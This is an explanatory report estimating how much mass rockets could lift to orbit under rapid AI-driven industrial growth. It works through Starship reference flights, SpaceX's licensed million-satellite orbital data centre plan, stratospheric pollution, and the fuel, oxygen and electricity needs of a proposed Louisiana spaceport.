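# Physical limits on how much mass rockets can lift from Earth to orbit during rapid AI-driven industrial growth

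## How rockets lift mass to orbit, and what can limit the total

Launch vehicles are rockets that carry satellites, people or supplies into space, mostly to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. For decades almost every rocket flew only once, and the cost of building a new one for each trip kept traffic small. The American company SpaceX is now close to operating a very large, fully reusable rocket. If that makes launches cheap, and if artificial intelligence takes over enough design and factory work for industry to grow far faster, cost may no longer limit the total mass launched. Other limits would remain: the supply of fuel and oxygen, the number of launch pads, the danger to people under the flight path, the loss of airspace for airliners, and harm to the ozone layer and the climate. Comparing these limits requires converting each into tonnes lifted per year.

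### Why a rocket is mostly propellant

An object in low orbit moves sideways at about 7.8 km per second, fast enough that the ground curves away beneath it as it falls. On the way up a rocket loses roughly another 1.6 km per second to gravity and air resistance, so its engines have to supply about 9.4 km per second in all. They do it by throwing mass backwards. The trouble is that the propellant for the last minute of flight has to ride along during all the earlier minutes, and lifting it takes more propellant, which also needs lifting. The rocket equation captures this:

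Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass before the burn, m₁ is its mass afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. Engines that burn methane with oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 3.3 km per second near the ground and 3.7 km per second in a vacuum. At an average of 3.6 km per second, a rocket that reaches orbit without dropping any stages must have 13.6 times as much mass before the burn as after it. Propellant therefore makes up 93% of the launch mass, leaving 7% for the tanks, engines and cargo.

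That margin is so thin that orbital rockets are built in stages and drop their big empty tanks partway. SpaceX's Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship. In round numbers close to the real vehicle's, the booster holds 3,500 tonnes of propellant and weighs 250 tonnes empty, the upper stage holds 1,500 and weighs 150 empty, and the cargo is 150 tonnes. The whole stack weighs 5,550 tonnes at liftoff, and cargo is less than 3% of that. When the booster has burned its propellant, 2,050 tonnes remain, and the equation gives 3.3 × ln(5,550 / 2,050), or about 3.3 km per second. The upper stage and its cargo then go from 1,800 tonnes to 300, which adds 3.7 × ln(6), or about 6.6, for a total of 9.9 km per second. The surplus over 9.4 roughly represents the propellant that both stages must save for the trip home.

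Good engineering can reduce a rocket's empty weight, and each tonne removed from the upper stage allows an extra tonne of cargo. But chemistry limits the exhaust speed. Liquid hydrogen, which gives the highest exhaust speed of the common fuels, reaches about 4.5 km per second and needs much bulkier tanks. Better manufacturing therefore can't get a chemical rocket to orbit on a small fraction of the propellant it uses now.

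### What reuse changes

Reusing rockets reduces spending on hardware. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues, writing in 2026 for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, compared the cost of reaching low Earth orbit on the largest rockets. The Saturn V of the Apollo programme cost about $10,700 per kilogram in today's money, and NASA's current SLS costs about $28,500. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy costs $2,350 when no part is recovered and $1,400 when the boosters are. They give a range of $67 to $900 for a fully reusable Starship, but this is closer to a goal than a price because it relies on remarks Musk made in 2022 and assumes a full cargo hold.

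Reuse does nothing to cut the propellant behind each tonne of cargo, and in fact it pushes the figure up. A stage that returns has to carry landing propellant and, if it comes back from orbit, a heat shield, all of which displaces cargo. Jones and colleagues list 150 tonnes for Starship when both stages return and 250 tonnes when only part of the vehicle does. On 5,000 tonnes of propellant, that is 33 tonnes burned per tonne lifted, against 20. So the limits that depend on combustion, both the supply of fuel and the exhaust left in the air, grow in step with the tonnage however cheap a flight becomes. (Whether customers would want so much lift is a separate question, and Jones and colleagues think it too early to tell.)

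### Launches in 2025, and Starship in late 2026

Counts of orbital launch attempts in 2025 differ slightly because some include Starship, which made five test flights that year, all short of orbit by design. The trade outlet SpaceNews excluded them and counted 324 attempts worldwide, a figure repeated in the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026). Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who keeps the most widely used launch records, includes near-orbital Starship tests and counts 329, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026); 321 of those reached orbit or came very close. Scientific American's *How many spaceports does the U.S. need?* gives 181 launches from US soil, as does Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which includes all five Starship flights.

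The mass launched is harder to determine than the number of launches because operators do not always publish what their satellites weigh. McDowell's running tables, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, put the payload launched in 2025 at 3,194 tonnes, of which 2,712 were American. His annual report, as quoted by Aviation Week, gives a higher American figure of 2,921 tonnes. The consultancy BryceTech estimates a lower world total of 2,700 tonnes in its *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. About 3,200 tonnes is a reasonable working figure, or about ten tonnes per successful launch.

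None of that went up on Starship, which first reached orbit in September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight. Smith (2026), in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*, reports that the upper stage then made a controlled landing in the Indian Ocean. The fifteenth flight lifted off on 13 November. Its upper stage released 26 Starlink internet satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned after 22.5 hours to its Texas launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it in the air. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, describes this as the first such catch of a stage returning from orbit. SpaceX diverted the booster to a splashdown offshore after an alarm in its fuel system.

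As of early December 2026, Starship has therefore flown fifteen times, twice to orbit. The tower arms have caught three boosters, on flights 5, 7 and 8, and one upper stage, but no flight has yet returned both stages. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, points out that SpaceX has flown a used booster only twice and has not shown that it can refly either stage quickly. The same article gives Musk's target as 10,000 launches a year by 2030. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*, reported that, as of August, the company expected at least one flight a day within about a year. That would be 73 times the 2025 rate. The remaining obstacles to full reuse now look more practical than fundamental, but the economics depend on flying the same hardware again within days, which nobody has done with a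 rocket of this size.

### The reference flight

This report uses a reference flight as a common unit for comparing the output of a gas plant with the results of an ozone simulation. The flight is one launch of a fully reusable Starship-class rocket, which carries 150 tonnes to low Earth orbit and uses about 1,000 tonnes of methane and 4,000 tonnes of liquid oxygen.

A Starship carrying 150 tonnes would be somewhat better than the version now flying, V3, which can carry up to 100 tonnes, compared with 35 for its predecessor, according to Fortune (2026). The Space Review describes V3 as the version SpaceX means to put into service. SpaceX forecast a capacity of 200 tonnes for later versions in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, according to isstracker.pl's *Starship underpins SpaceXs growth ambitions*. The 150-tonne figure is midway between V3's capacity and that forecast, and matches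 the capacity that Jones and colleagues list. At V3's 100 tonnes, each tonne lifted needs 50 tonnes of propellant instead of 33, and lifting the same total mass takes 50% more flights.

The propellant figures are also round. They assume four tonnes of oxygen per tonne of methane, the ratio required for complete combustion. Real engines of this type use about 3.6 to 1, which would make the split nearer 1,100 tonnes of methane and 3,900 tonnes of oxygen. The total of 5,000 tonnes may be slightly low, because V3's upper stage has larger tanks than V2's. Errors of 10% hardly matter here, because the launch rates under discussion span a factor of a thousand.

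| Reference flights per year | Average gap between launches | Mass lifted (million tonnes) | Multiple of 2025 | Propellant burned (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 0.15 | 47 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 1.5 | 470 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5.3 minutes | 15 | 4,700 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 150 | 47,000 | 5,000 |

Everything the world lifted in 2025 would fit on 21 or 22 reference flights. All the payload lifted since the start of the space age would fit on about 305. Jonathan's Space Pages put that total at about 45,800 tonnes, counting the Space Shuttles themselves. The top row is therefore far beyond anything done so far, but within the range of current plans. Scientific American reports that US policy is for the country's launch ranges to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, and SpaceX's goal of a million tonnes a year would take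 some 6,700 reference flights. The propellant for the bottom row would outweigh all the crude oil the world now pumps in a year.

### From pads to tonnes

How much a set of launch sites can lift follows from four numbers:

tonnes per year = pads × launches per pad per year × tonnes per launch × share of launches that succeed

Ten pads that each launch once a day, with 150 tonnes aboard and a 98% success rate, lift about 537,000 tonnes a year. The launch rate per pad has the most room for improvement, and it depends on pad turnaround, the time between successive launches from the same pad. At one launch per pad per day, 100,000 flights a year need 274 pads. At one launch per pad per hour, they need 12. Hourly launches would be especially demanding for Starship because SpaceX plans to catch the returning stages with the same towers that launch them, so each flight requires a site to handle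 one launch and two catches.

Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% adds only 1% to the tonnage, but each failure avoided is one that could have dropped wreckage, destroyed a pad or grounded the fleet. Eight of the 329 launch attempts in 2025 failed to reach orbit. At that rate, 10,000 flights a year would bring about 240 failures, or two every three days. A launch industry of that size would need reliability closer to an airline's than to a rocket company's, more to protect people on the ground than to deliver extra cargo.

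### Three kinds of limit

A resource limit is a launch rate that no operator can exceed because a material, an energy source or a usable place runs out. Natural gas, which is mostly methane, is an example. A million reference flights would burn a billion tonnes of methane, roughly a third of the gas the world now produces in a year, and three million would burn nearly all of it. Chemists can also make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, but then the supply of electricity would limit launches instead.

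A build-up limit only delays a given launch rate, because plants, pads or vehicles take time to build. Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation told Scientific American that American spaceports are short of the buildings where crews prepare satellites for launch, and that on-site fuel storage and even certain bridges also limit traffic. Physics does not prevent anyone from building more of these facilities, and rapid industrial growth would ease limits of this kind most directly.

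A damage limit is a launch rate that is physically possible but causes harm that people may refuse to accept. For example, McDowell told Scientific American that he thinks too many people live near Vandenberg Space Force Base in California for frequent, noisy Starship launches to be tolerable. The limit there depends on how much noise the neighbours will accept and who has the power to overrule them.

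The categories overlap in practice. Vandenberg matters because it faces open ocean to the south, which suits launches into orbits that pass over the poles. Similar launches from Florida or Texas would fly too close to large cities, and the spaceport in Alaska has Arctic winters. Local objections to noise can therefore leave the country short of usable coast if they rule out even one site.

### Where the exhaust goes

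Some of the most serious damage limits concern the atmosphere and depend on its layers. The lowest layer, the troposphere, reaches up to about 10 km near the poles and 17 km in the tropics. Air there gets colder with height, so warm air from the ground keeps rising and turning over, which makes clouds and rain. Rain typically washes soot from a lorry or a chimney out of the air within a week or so.

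The stratosphere lies above the troposphere, extends to about 50 km, and holds most of the world's ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet sunlight and heats the air around it, so temperature rises with height. Because the warmer air is on top, the air does not turn over. The layer is also extremely dry, so no rain washes particles out. Fine particles fall very slowly, and most leave only with a slow circulation that carries air up in the tropics and down towards the poles over several years. The mesosphere extends from 50 to about 85 km, and much of the material from returning satellites burns away there.

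Airliners cruise at 10 to 12 km, while rockets run their engines through the whole stratosphere and are the only large human source of exhaust in its upper part. Pollutants stay there much longer than in the troposphere, and the amount in the air levels off at yearly emissions multiplied by average lifetime. If 1,000 tonnes of soot enter the troposphere each year and last a week, about 20 tonnes are in the air at any moment. If the same amount enters the stratosphere and lasts three years, 3,000 tonnes are in the air. Comparing rockets with aircraft or ships by tonnes of soot emitted therefore greatly understates the harm from rockets.

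Four substances matter most. Black carbon is soot, particles from incomplete combustion that absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. Alumina, or aluminium oxide, comes from solid-fuel rockets and from aluminium that burns up on re-entry, and ozone-destroying reactions can occur on its surface. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form wherever air gets very hot, including around a spacecraft during re-entry, and they also destroy ozone. Water vapour is harmless near the ground, but the stratosphere has so little of it that adding more can alter both chemistry and climate. Researchers express exhaust emissions as an emission index, the grams of a pollutant per kilogram of propellant burned. An index of 1 would mean 5 tonnes of the pollutant per reference flight, or 50,000 tonnes a year at 10,000 annual flights.

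They express the consequences in two further units. The first is the Dobson unit, which measures the ozone column, meaning all the ozone above a point on the ground. At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, every 100 units of ozone would form a layer 1 mm thick. A typical column is about 300 units, or 3 mm, so a 1% loss is 3 units. The second is watts per square metre, which measures radiative forcing, the change a pollutant causes in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it sends back to space. The carbon dioxide people have added since 1750 accounts for a little over 2 watts per square metre, while estimates for rockets are usually in thousandths of a watt per square metre.

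## SpaceX's plan to lift a million tonnes a year

SpaceX's plan to put data centres in orbit would create the largest launch demand of any company's formal proposal. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to a million satellites carrying AI chips, a network now called Starmind. In a public notice five days later, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the network as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", which is a civilization that uses the full power output of its star.

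In its Form S-1 in May, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, SpaceX set a goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year. It estimated that this would require launching about a million tonnes a year, roughly 300 times what the whole world launched in 2025. At that rate, SpaceX would take under three days to match everything it has launched since 2023, which Fortune puts at about 7,400 tonnes, citing the same filing.

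### What the licence allows

The FCC approved part of the application on 25 November 2026, in order DA 26-1273, and deferred the rest. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the approved orbits are 500 to 1,002 km high, while the application described a system reaching 2,000 km. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency control, and must stop any transmission that causes documented interference.

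CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. The FCC has not yet decided whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites other than by burning them up in the atmosphere. Canales (2026) points out in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* that the FCC required no bond (a deposit the operator loses if it fails to build) and carried out no environmental review.

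SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. The first deadline is easy to meet, since the company told investors it could start deploying computing satellites as early as 2028. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists 2040 as the date for the complete fleet, as do CircleID and EconoTimes, but Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the FCC did not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all. These accounts can both be true, because when an operator misses a late deadline, the FCC ordinarily cuts the licence down to the satellites already flying, and it would probably do the same to SpaceX.

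The FCC's November order covers only satellites. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, so the order created an enormous demand for flights without authorizing any more of them.

### Why computing in orbit is heavy

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A data centre on the ground draws power from the grid and usually removes the heat with air or water. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC in March in reply to objectors, SpaceX argues that satellites avoid the strain on grids, land and water because they have near-constant sunlight and can radiate their heat into space. But each satellite needs its own power and cooling systems, which rockets must also lift into orbit.

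Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the planned fleet's output at 120 gigawatts from a million satellites, or 120 kilowatts each. The fleet would run tens of millions of top-end AI chips, perhaps as many as 100 million. With 100 million, each satellite would carry 100 chips and have 1.2 kilowatts available per chip.

The S-1 goal of 100 gigawatts from a million tonnes works out to 10 kg per kilowatt, so a 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.2 tonnes. A rough design shows that this is very light. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar panels that convert 22% of it yield about 300 watts per square metre, so 120 kilowatts takes 400 square metres of panel, nearly the area of a basketball court. A radiator at 57 °C that emits from both faces sheds at most about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre, so the satellite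 also needs 100 square metres of radiator. If the panels weigh 1 kg per square metre and the radiators 3 kg, together they weigh 700 kg, which leaves 500 kg for the chips, frame, thrusters and lasers.

For comparison, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a ground-based rack of 72 AI chips, also draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes without solar panels. Much of that weight is metalwork and plumbing that a satellite designer could replace with something lighter, but SpaceX would have to remove most of it to meet its target. Each kilogram per kilowatt above the target adds 100,000 tonnes a year, or 667 reference flights, to the mass SpaceX must launch to reach its 100-gigawatt goal.

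### From kilowatts to launches

The number of flights follows from three quantities:

launches per year = power added per year × mass per kilowatt / payload per launch

A hundred gigawatts is 100 million kilowatts, which at 10 kg per kilowatt comes to a million tonnes. Lifting that much in a year would take 6,667 launches at the reference payload of 150 tonnes, or about 18 a day, one every 79 minutes. At V3's 100 tonnes, it would take 10,000 launches, or 27 a day. Both totals fit SpaceX's phrase "thousands of launches per year".

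Published figures for the number of flights include one an hour, 25 to 30 a day, and 15,300 a year. Dividing a million tonnes by the annual number of flights gives the payload per flight needed for each figure to be correct.

| Launch rate | Flights a year | Payload per flight needed to lift 1 million tonnes | Satellites per flight at 1.2 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 a day | 5,000 | 200 tonnes | 167 |
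| 18 a day (reference flight) | 6,667 | 150 tonnes | 125 |
| One an hour | 8,760 | 114 tonnes | 95 |
| 25 to 30 a day | 9,125 to 10,950 | 110 to 91 tonnes | 91 to 76 |
| 42 a day | 15,300 | 65 tonnes | 54 |

At V3's 100 tonnes per flight, lifting a million tonnes a year would take 25 to 30 flights a day. Hourly flights with the 200 tonnes that SpaceX forecasts for later Starships would lift 1.75 million tonnes a year, which is closer to the "millions of tons" in the company's March filing.

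The figure of 15,300 flights is harder to explain by payload alone, because 65 tonnes per flight is well below what V3 can carry. Heavier satellites would explain it. At 100 tonnes per flight, 15,300 flights lift 1.53 million tonnes, or 15.3 kg per kilowatt and 1.84 tonnes per satellite. Bulky satellites could also explain it, if they fill the cargo hold before reaching the weight limit. The launch total is consistent with both explanations, and either would mean about 50% more flights than V3 needs on SpaceX's own numbers.

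The choice of orbit also raises the number of flights. SpaceX's March filing includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, almost exactly half of them in near-polar orbits, which can keep a satellite in sunlight nearly all the time. But a rocket heading for a near-polar orbit doesn't get the push from the Earth's rotation that an eastward launch gets, so it has to supply about 0.47 km per second more velocity than it would to reach the other half of the layout. On the round numbers for Starship in the previous section, that cuts the cargo from 150 tonnes to about 110. If half the mass went to such orbits, a million tonnes would take about 7,800 flights instead of 6,667. Many of those flights would also have to launch from a coast like Vandenberg's.

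### A million satellites or a million tonnes

The licence and the S-1 goal require very different amounts of lift. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, the goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take 833,000 new satellites annually, which would use up SpaceX's whole licence in about 14 months.

The number of launches needed after that depends on how long the satellites last. SpaceX designs its Starlink satellites for about five years. If the computing satellites last as long, a fleet of a million needs 200,000 replacements a year, weighing 240,000 tonnes, which takes 1,600 reference flights. A ten-year life would halve those numbers. If SpaceX instead launched 100 gigawatts every year, satellites with a five-year life would build up to a fleet of 500 gigawatts and more than four million satellites, after which every new satellite would replace an old one. Chips may limit a satellite's useful life,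 because an operator might want to replace a working satellite whose processors have fallen far behind newer ones.

The licence deadlines set a slower schedule than the one in the S-1. The table assumes 1.2 tonnes per satellite, launches at an even pace between deadlines, and no replacement satellites.

| Period | Satellites to add | Tonnes per year | Reference flights per year | V3 flights per year |
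|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 to November 2035 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 400 | 600 |
| November 2035 to November 2038 | 400,000 | 160,000 | 1,067 | 1,600 |
| November 2038 to November 2040 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

If satellites last five years, the first 100,000 would wear out between 2038 and 2040, and replacing them would raise the total in the last row to 2,400 reference flights a year. Even then, SpaceX could meet every deadline with about a third of the traffic its investors have heard about.

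Both targets far exceed what US authorities currently permit. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year approved or cleared across three US sites. At 150 tonnes each, they would lift 21,750 tonnes a year, or 2.2% of the S-1 goal. That is enough for about 18,000 computing satellites a year. If each lasts five years, the fleet would level off at about 91,000, short of the 100,000 required by 2035. In practice it would be smaller still, because Starlink and NASA's Moon programme need some of the same flights. However, the authorities could raise this regulatory limit long before 2035.

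### Doubts about the plan

PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that scientists greeted the licence with both scepticism and alarm.

SpaceX has given the sceptics some material. Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the company warned investors its orbital computing plans are technically complex and unproven, and may never be commercially viable. Warnings like this are weak evidence of private doubt, since companies selling shares routinely list everything that could go wrong to protect themselves from lawsuits. Canales is more definite and expects a pilot fleet at most, citing launch capacity, cooling, and chips that fail or age in orbit. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite operator that petitioned against the licence, and discloses this.)

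The argument about launch capacity matters most here. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, reported in July that SpaceX had stopped taking bookings for shared commercial flights beyond late 2028. SpaceX's main rocket, Falcon 9, made 165 flights in 2025, and 123 of them carried Starlink satellites. Canales concluded that launch capacity had become scarcer than money or radio spectrum, and that easing the shortage depended on Starship, which had not yet put a working satellite in orbit. That last point no longer holds after Starship's November flight, but the objection about scale does, because going from two orbital flights in 2026 to 6,667 a year takes nearly twelve doublings.

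Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, told the FCC that SpaceX was unlikely to deploy the system and that approving it would harm competition. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but the two complaints could both be true, because permission for a million satellites might discourage rivals from planning for the same orbits even if SpaceX launched very few. SpaceX also replied, more convincingly, that it claims no exclusive right to any orbit.

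Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its fleet would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km. It got this figure by drawing a tube 1 km wide around each orbital path. The sample layout has 1,544 such paths, each about 45,000 km long, which does give 0.005%. But a small share of the volume doesn't guarantee easy passage. In the near-polar part of the layout, more than 11,000 satellites follow one another around a single ring, 4 km apart. At orbital speed, one passes any given point about every half second. A rocket bound for a higher orbit would have to cross between the rings, and SpaceX says that limiting the number of rings leaves enough launch windows.

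Dead satellites would make this harder, since they can't steer out of the way. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of them in orbit. SpaceX points to Starlink, which had one inactive satellite in orbit as of March after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation.

### SpaceX's environmental case and its offer to go slowly

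SpaceX argues that orbital computing is cleaner than building more data centres on the ground, and its case is strong on carbon dioxide from launches. A reference flight burns 6.7 tonnes of methane per tonne of cargo, so launching a satellite that weighs 10 kg per kilowatt takes 67 kg of methane per kilowatt and releases about 180 kg of carbon dioxide. A gas-fired power station supplying one kilowatt for five years would emit about 17,500 kg, roughly a hundred times as much. The comparison leaves out emissions from making the satellites and the liquid oxygen, but those would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion.

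SpaceX's claim that reuse cuts carbon emissions per tonne launched is weaker, because reuse means building fewer rockets but burning more propellant per tonne of cargo. A comparison with gas-fired power stations also omits the soot and other pollutants that rockets leave in the stratosphere.

The FCC received more than 1,400 public comments, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX proposes phased rollout for 1M-satellite data centre network* (2026). SpaceX opposed a full environmental review. It argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the effects of their decisions, does not cover operations in space, and that other agencies already examine launches under the act. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) objected that SpaceX had dismissed environmental and sustainability concerns as "baseless fearmongering" without addressing them. This is a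 little unfair, since SpaceX used the phrase about its competitors' estimates of collision risk and called questions about the atmosphere reasonable.

SpaceX offered to deploy in phases instead of undergoing a review. It would begin with far fewer satellites and re-entries than the licence allows, measure the effects on the atmosphere, compare them with the models, and adjust before expanding. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain harm, and it would produce evidence that simulations alone cannot provide. But SpaceX did not say how many satellites the first phase would include, how long it would last, or what measurement would make the company stop. According to Newsweek, the twice-yearly reports that the FCC requires cover the number of satellites launched, in contact and removed from service.

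The deadlines also limit how long the first phase can last. If SpaceX launched its first computing satellite in 2033, it would have two years to reach 100,000, but fine particles can stay in the stratosphere for several years. Starting in 2028 would give scientists up to seven years of measurements before the 2035 deadline, provided that SpaceX launched enough satellites for the effects to show up.

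## Starbase Louisiana: making enough fuel and oxygen

On 25 August 2026, SpaceX and Louisiana's governor announced plans for a $100 billion spaceport in the state. Hong (2026), in *SpaceX says it's building its largest spaceport yet*, gives the site's area as about 125,000 acres (506 square kilometres) and quotes Musk's aim of more than 30 Starship flights a day. At 30 reference flights a day, the site alone would lift 1.64 million tonnes a year.

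SpaceX expects to start building Starbase Louisiana in 2027 and to launch from it as early as 2029. The plans include five launch complexes with two pads each, a propellant plant and a power station (Louisiana Economic Development, *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*). SpaceX will pay for the generating capacity it needs, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX in Louisiana*. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, called the site a "self-sustaining spaceport" with ready access to natural gas (Dinner 2026, *Starbase Louisiana*). At 30 flights a day, the site would have to produce 30,000 tonnes of liquid methane and 120,000 tonnes of liquid oxygen daily.

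### From gas and air to a full rocket

Besides methane, pipeline gas contains small amounts of water, carbon dioxide, sulphur, mercury and heavier hydrocarbons. The plant has to purify the gas before liquefying it, because water and carbon dioxide would freeze and block the equipment, and mercury corrodes aluminium heat exchangers. The FAA's environmental review, *Starship-Super Heavy LC-39A Final EIS Executive Summary* (2026), describes the equipment SpaceX plans for a Starship pad at Kennedy Space Center. Compounds called amines would bind and remove the carbon dioxide, and a column up to 30 metres tall would remove the heavier hydrocarbons. A refrigeration plant would then cool the methane to about −162 °C, turning it into a liquid with a six-hundredth of the gas's volume.

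Oxygen comes from air separation, which cools air until it liquefies and then distils it. Nitrogen boils at −196 °C and oxygen at −183 °C, so inside a tall column the nitrogen rises as vapour while liquid oxygen collects at the bottom. Oxygen makes up 23% of air by mass, so the 4,000 tonnes of oxygen for a reference flight require about 17,000 tonnes of air, which would fill a cube 240 metres on each side.

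Chilling liquid oxygen from its boiling point to 20 °C below makes it about 8% denser, so a rocket's tank holds about 8% more. SpaceX also uses large quantities of liquid nitrogen to chill and flush the loading system, according to Clark's *Fuel supply is a bottleneck for Starship*.

Insulated tanks hold the liquids until launch. For SLC-37, a Starship site at Cape Canaveral, NASASpaceflight (2025) reports planned storage of about 16,500 tons of oxygen, 6,500 of nitrogen and 5,000 of methane, which it says is enough for roughly 2.5 launches. By the reference flight's figures, that would be enough for about four launches. Larger future rockets, engine tests and losses to boiling could explain the difference. Loading a Starship takes a little under an hour, so the pumps must move about 100 tonnes a minute.

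If each of Louisiana's five complexes had a tank farm of that size, 30 flights a day would empty them all within 10 to 16 hours of a production failure. The plants would need spare units and a very reliable power supply.

### The energy needed for cold liquids

Separating oxygen from air takes surprisingly little energy in principle. Treating air as 21% oxygen and 79% nitrogen by volume, the minimum work to separate one mole of it (about 29 grams) is:

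W = −RT × (0.21 ln 0.21 + 0.79 ln 0.79)

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 25 °C the work is 1.27 kilojoules. If all of it is assigned to the oxygen, that is 53 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per tonne of oxygen.

Liquefying the oxygen takes more energy than separating it from air. A refrigerator has to move heat from the cold oxygen to the warm surroundings, and even a perfect one working between −183 °C and 25 °C needs 2.3 joules of work for each joule of heat it removes. The oxygen gives up much of its heat before it gets that cold, and removing that heat takes less work per joule. The minimum for cooling and condensing is about 175 kWh per tonne. Adding the minimum for separation brings the theoretical minimum for liquid oxygen to about 230 kWh per tonne.

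Existing plants typically use 400 to 650 kWh per tonne, and 500 is reasonable for a large new one. So better engineering, whether by people or AI, could cut the electricity per tonne by at most a little more than half. Liquefying a tonne of methane takes less, about 300 kWh, partly because the pressure of pipeline gas supplies some of the work.

One reference flight needs 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity for its oxygen and 300 for its methane. The methane releases about 13,900 megawatt-hours of heat when it burns. About a tenth of that energy goes into the cargo's speed and height, and most of the rest goes into the exhaust.

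### Checking an estimate for hourly flights

Thunder Said Energy's *Starship space launch* calculates that one Starship launch an hour would require 1.4 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, 9 million tonnes of liquefied gas and 34 million tonnes of oxygen a year, 1.4 gigawatts of power for compressors, and $20 billion of investment.

At one reference flight an hour, rockets burn 8.8 million tonnes of methane and 35 million tonnes of oxygen a year. A tonne of methane occupies about 52,000 cubic feet at ordinary temperature and pressure, so the flights use 1.25 billion cubic feet a day as fuel. This is close to Thunder Said Energy's figure of 1.2 billion. The consultancy's higher figure of 1.4 billion includes gas to power the plants.

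Its electricity figure of 1.4 gigawatts looks too low. That much power supplies 12.3 terawatt-hours a year. Liquefying 9 million tonnes of methane uses about 2.7 terawatt-hours, leaving 280 kWh for each tonne of oxygen. That is only about 20% above the theoretical minimum for liquid oxygen, and closer to what plants use to make oxygen gas. At 500 kWh per tonne of oxygen, hourly flights need 2.3 gigawatts. Generating that in efficient gas-fired power stations would bring total gas use to about 1.6 billion cubic feet a day.

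The $20 billion estimate is more plausible. Thunder Said Energy budgets $8–10 billion for liquefying methane and a similar sum for the oxygen plants. The methane figure is about $1,000 per tonne of annual capacity, in line with export terminals on the Gulf coast. A more realistic power supply might add a few billion dollars, a small part of the $100 billion budget for Louisiana. Thunder Said Energy estimates that propellant would cost about $5 per kilogram of cargo, compared with $67 for the whole launch at the low end of Jones and colleagues' range.

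### Thirty flights a day and a million a year

The table scales these quantities up and sets them beside approximate current output. Electricity covers only the oxygen and methane plants.

| Requirement | Hourly flights (8,760 a year) | 30 flights a day (10,950 a year) | 1,000,000 flights a year | Current output or capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas for fuel, billion cubic feet a day | 1.25 | 1.56 | 143 | US 108; world 405 |
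| Liquid methane, million tonnes a year | 8.8 | 11 | 1,000 | World liquefaction capacity 500 |
| Oxygen, million tonnes a year | 35 | 44 | 4,000 | World 400, mostly as gas |
| Electricity, average gigawatts | 2.3 | 2.9 | 263 | US 500; world 3,600 |

At 30 flights a day, Starbase Louisiana would use 1.4% of US natural gas output as fuel, and its liquefiers would have about 2% of the world's liquefaction capacity. Its propellant plants would draw 0.6% of the electricity the US generates. That is roughly a quarter of what the state now uses, which helps explain why Louisiana wants SpaceX to supply its own power.

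The spaceport's demand for oxygen would strain existing industry most. World production is uncertain because many steelworks and chemical plants make their own oxygen, but 400 million tonnes a year is a reasonable estimate. Thirty flights a day would need 11% of that. Thunder Said Energy describes the 34 million tonnes a year that hourly flights would need as almost 1% of the global industrial gas market. That can't be a share of oxygen by weight, since it would imply world output of at least 3.4 billion tonnes a year. Most producers deliver oxygen as a gas through pipes, so existing capacity to make liquid oxygen is much smaller than 400 million tonnes a year.

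These shares describe today's industry and are not permanent limits. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. A million flights a year would use 4 billion tonnes a year, about a tenth of what burning fossil fuels already consumes. At that rate, the oxygen would last 300,000 years even if plants replaced none of it. The oxygen supply is limited only by how fast companies can make compressors, heat exchangers and distillation columns.

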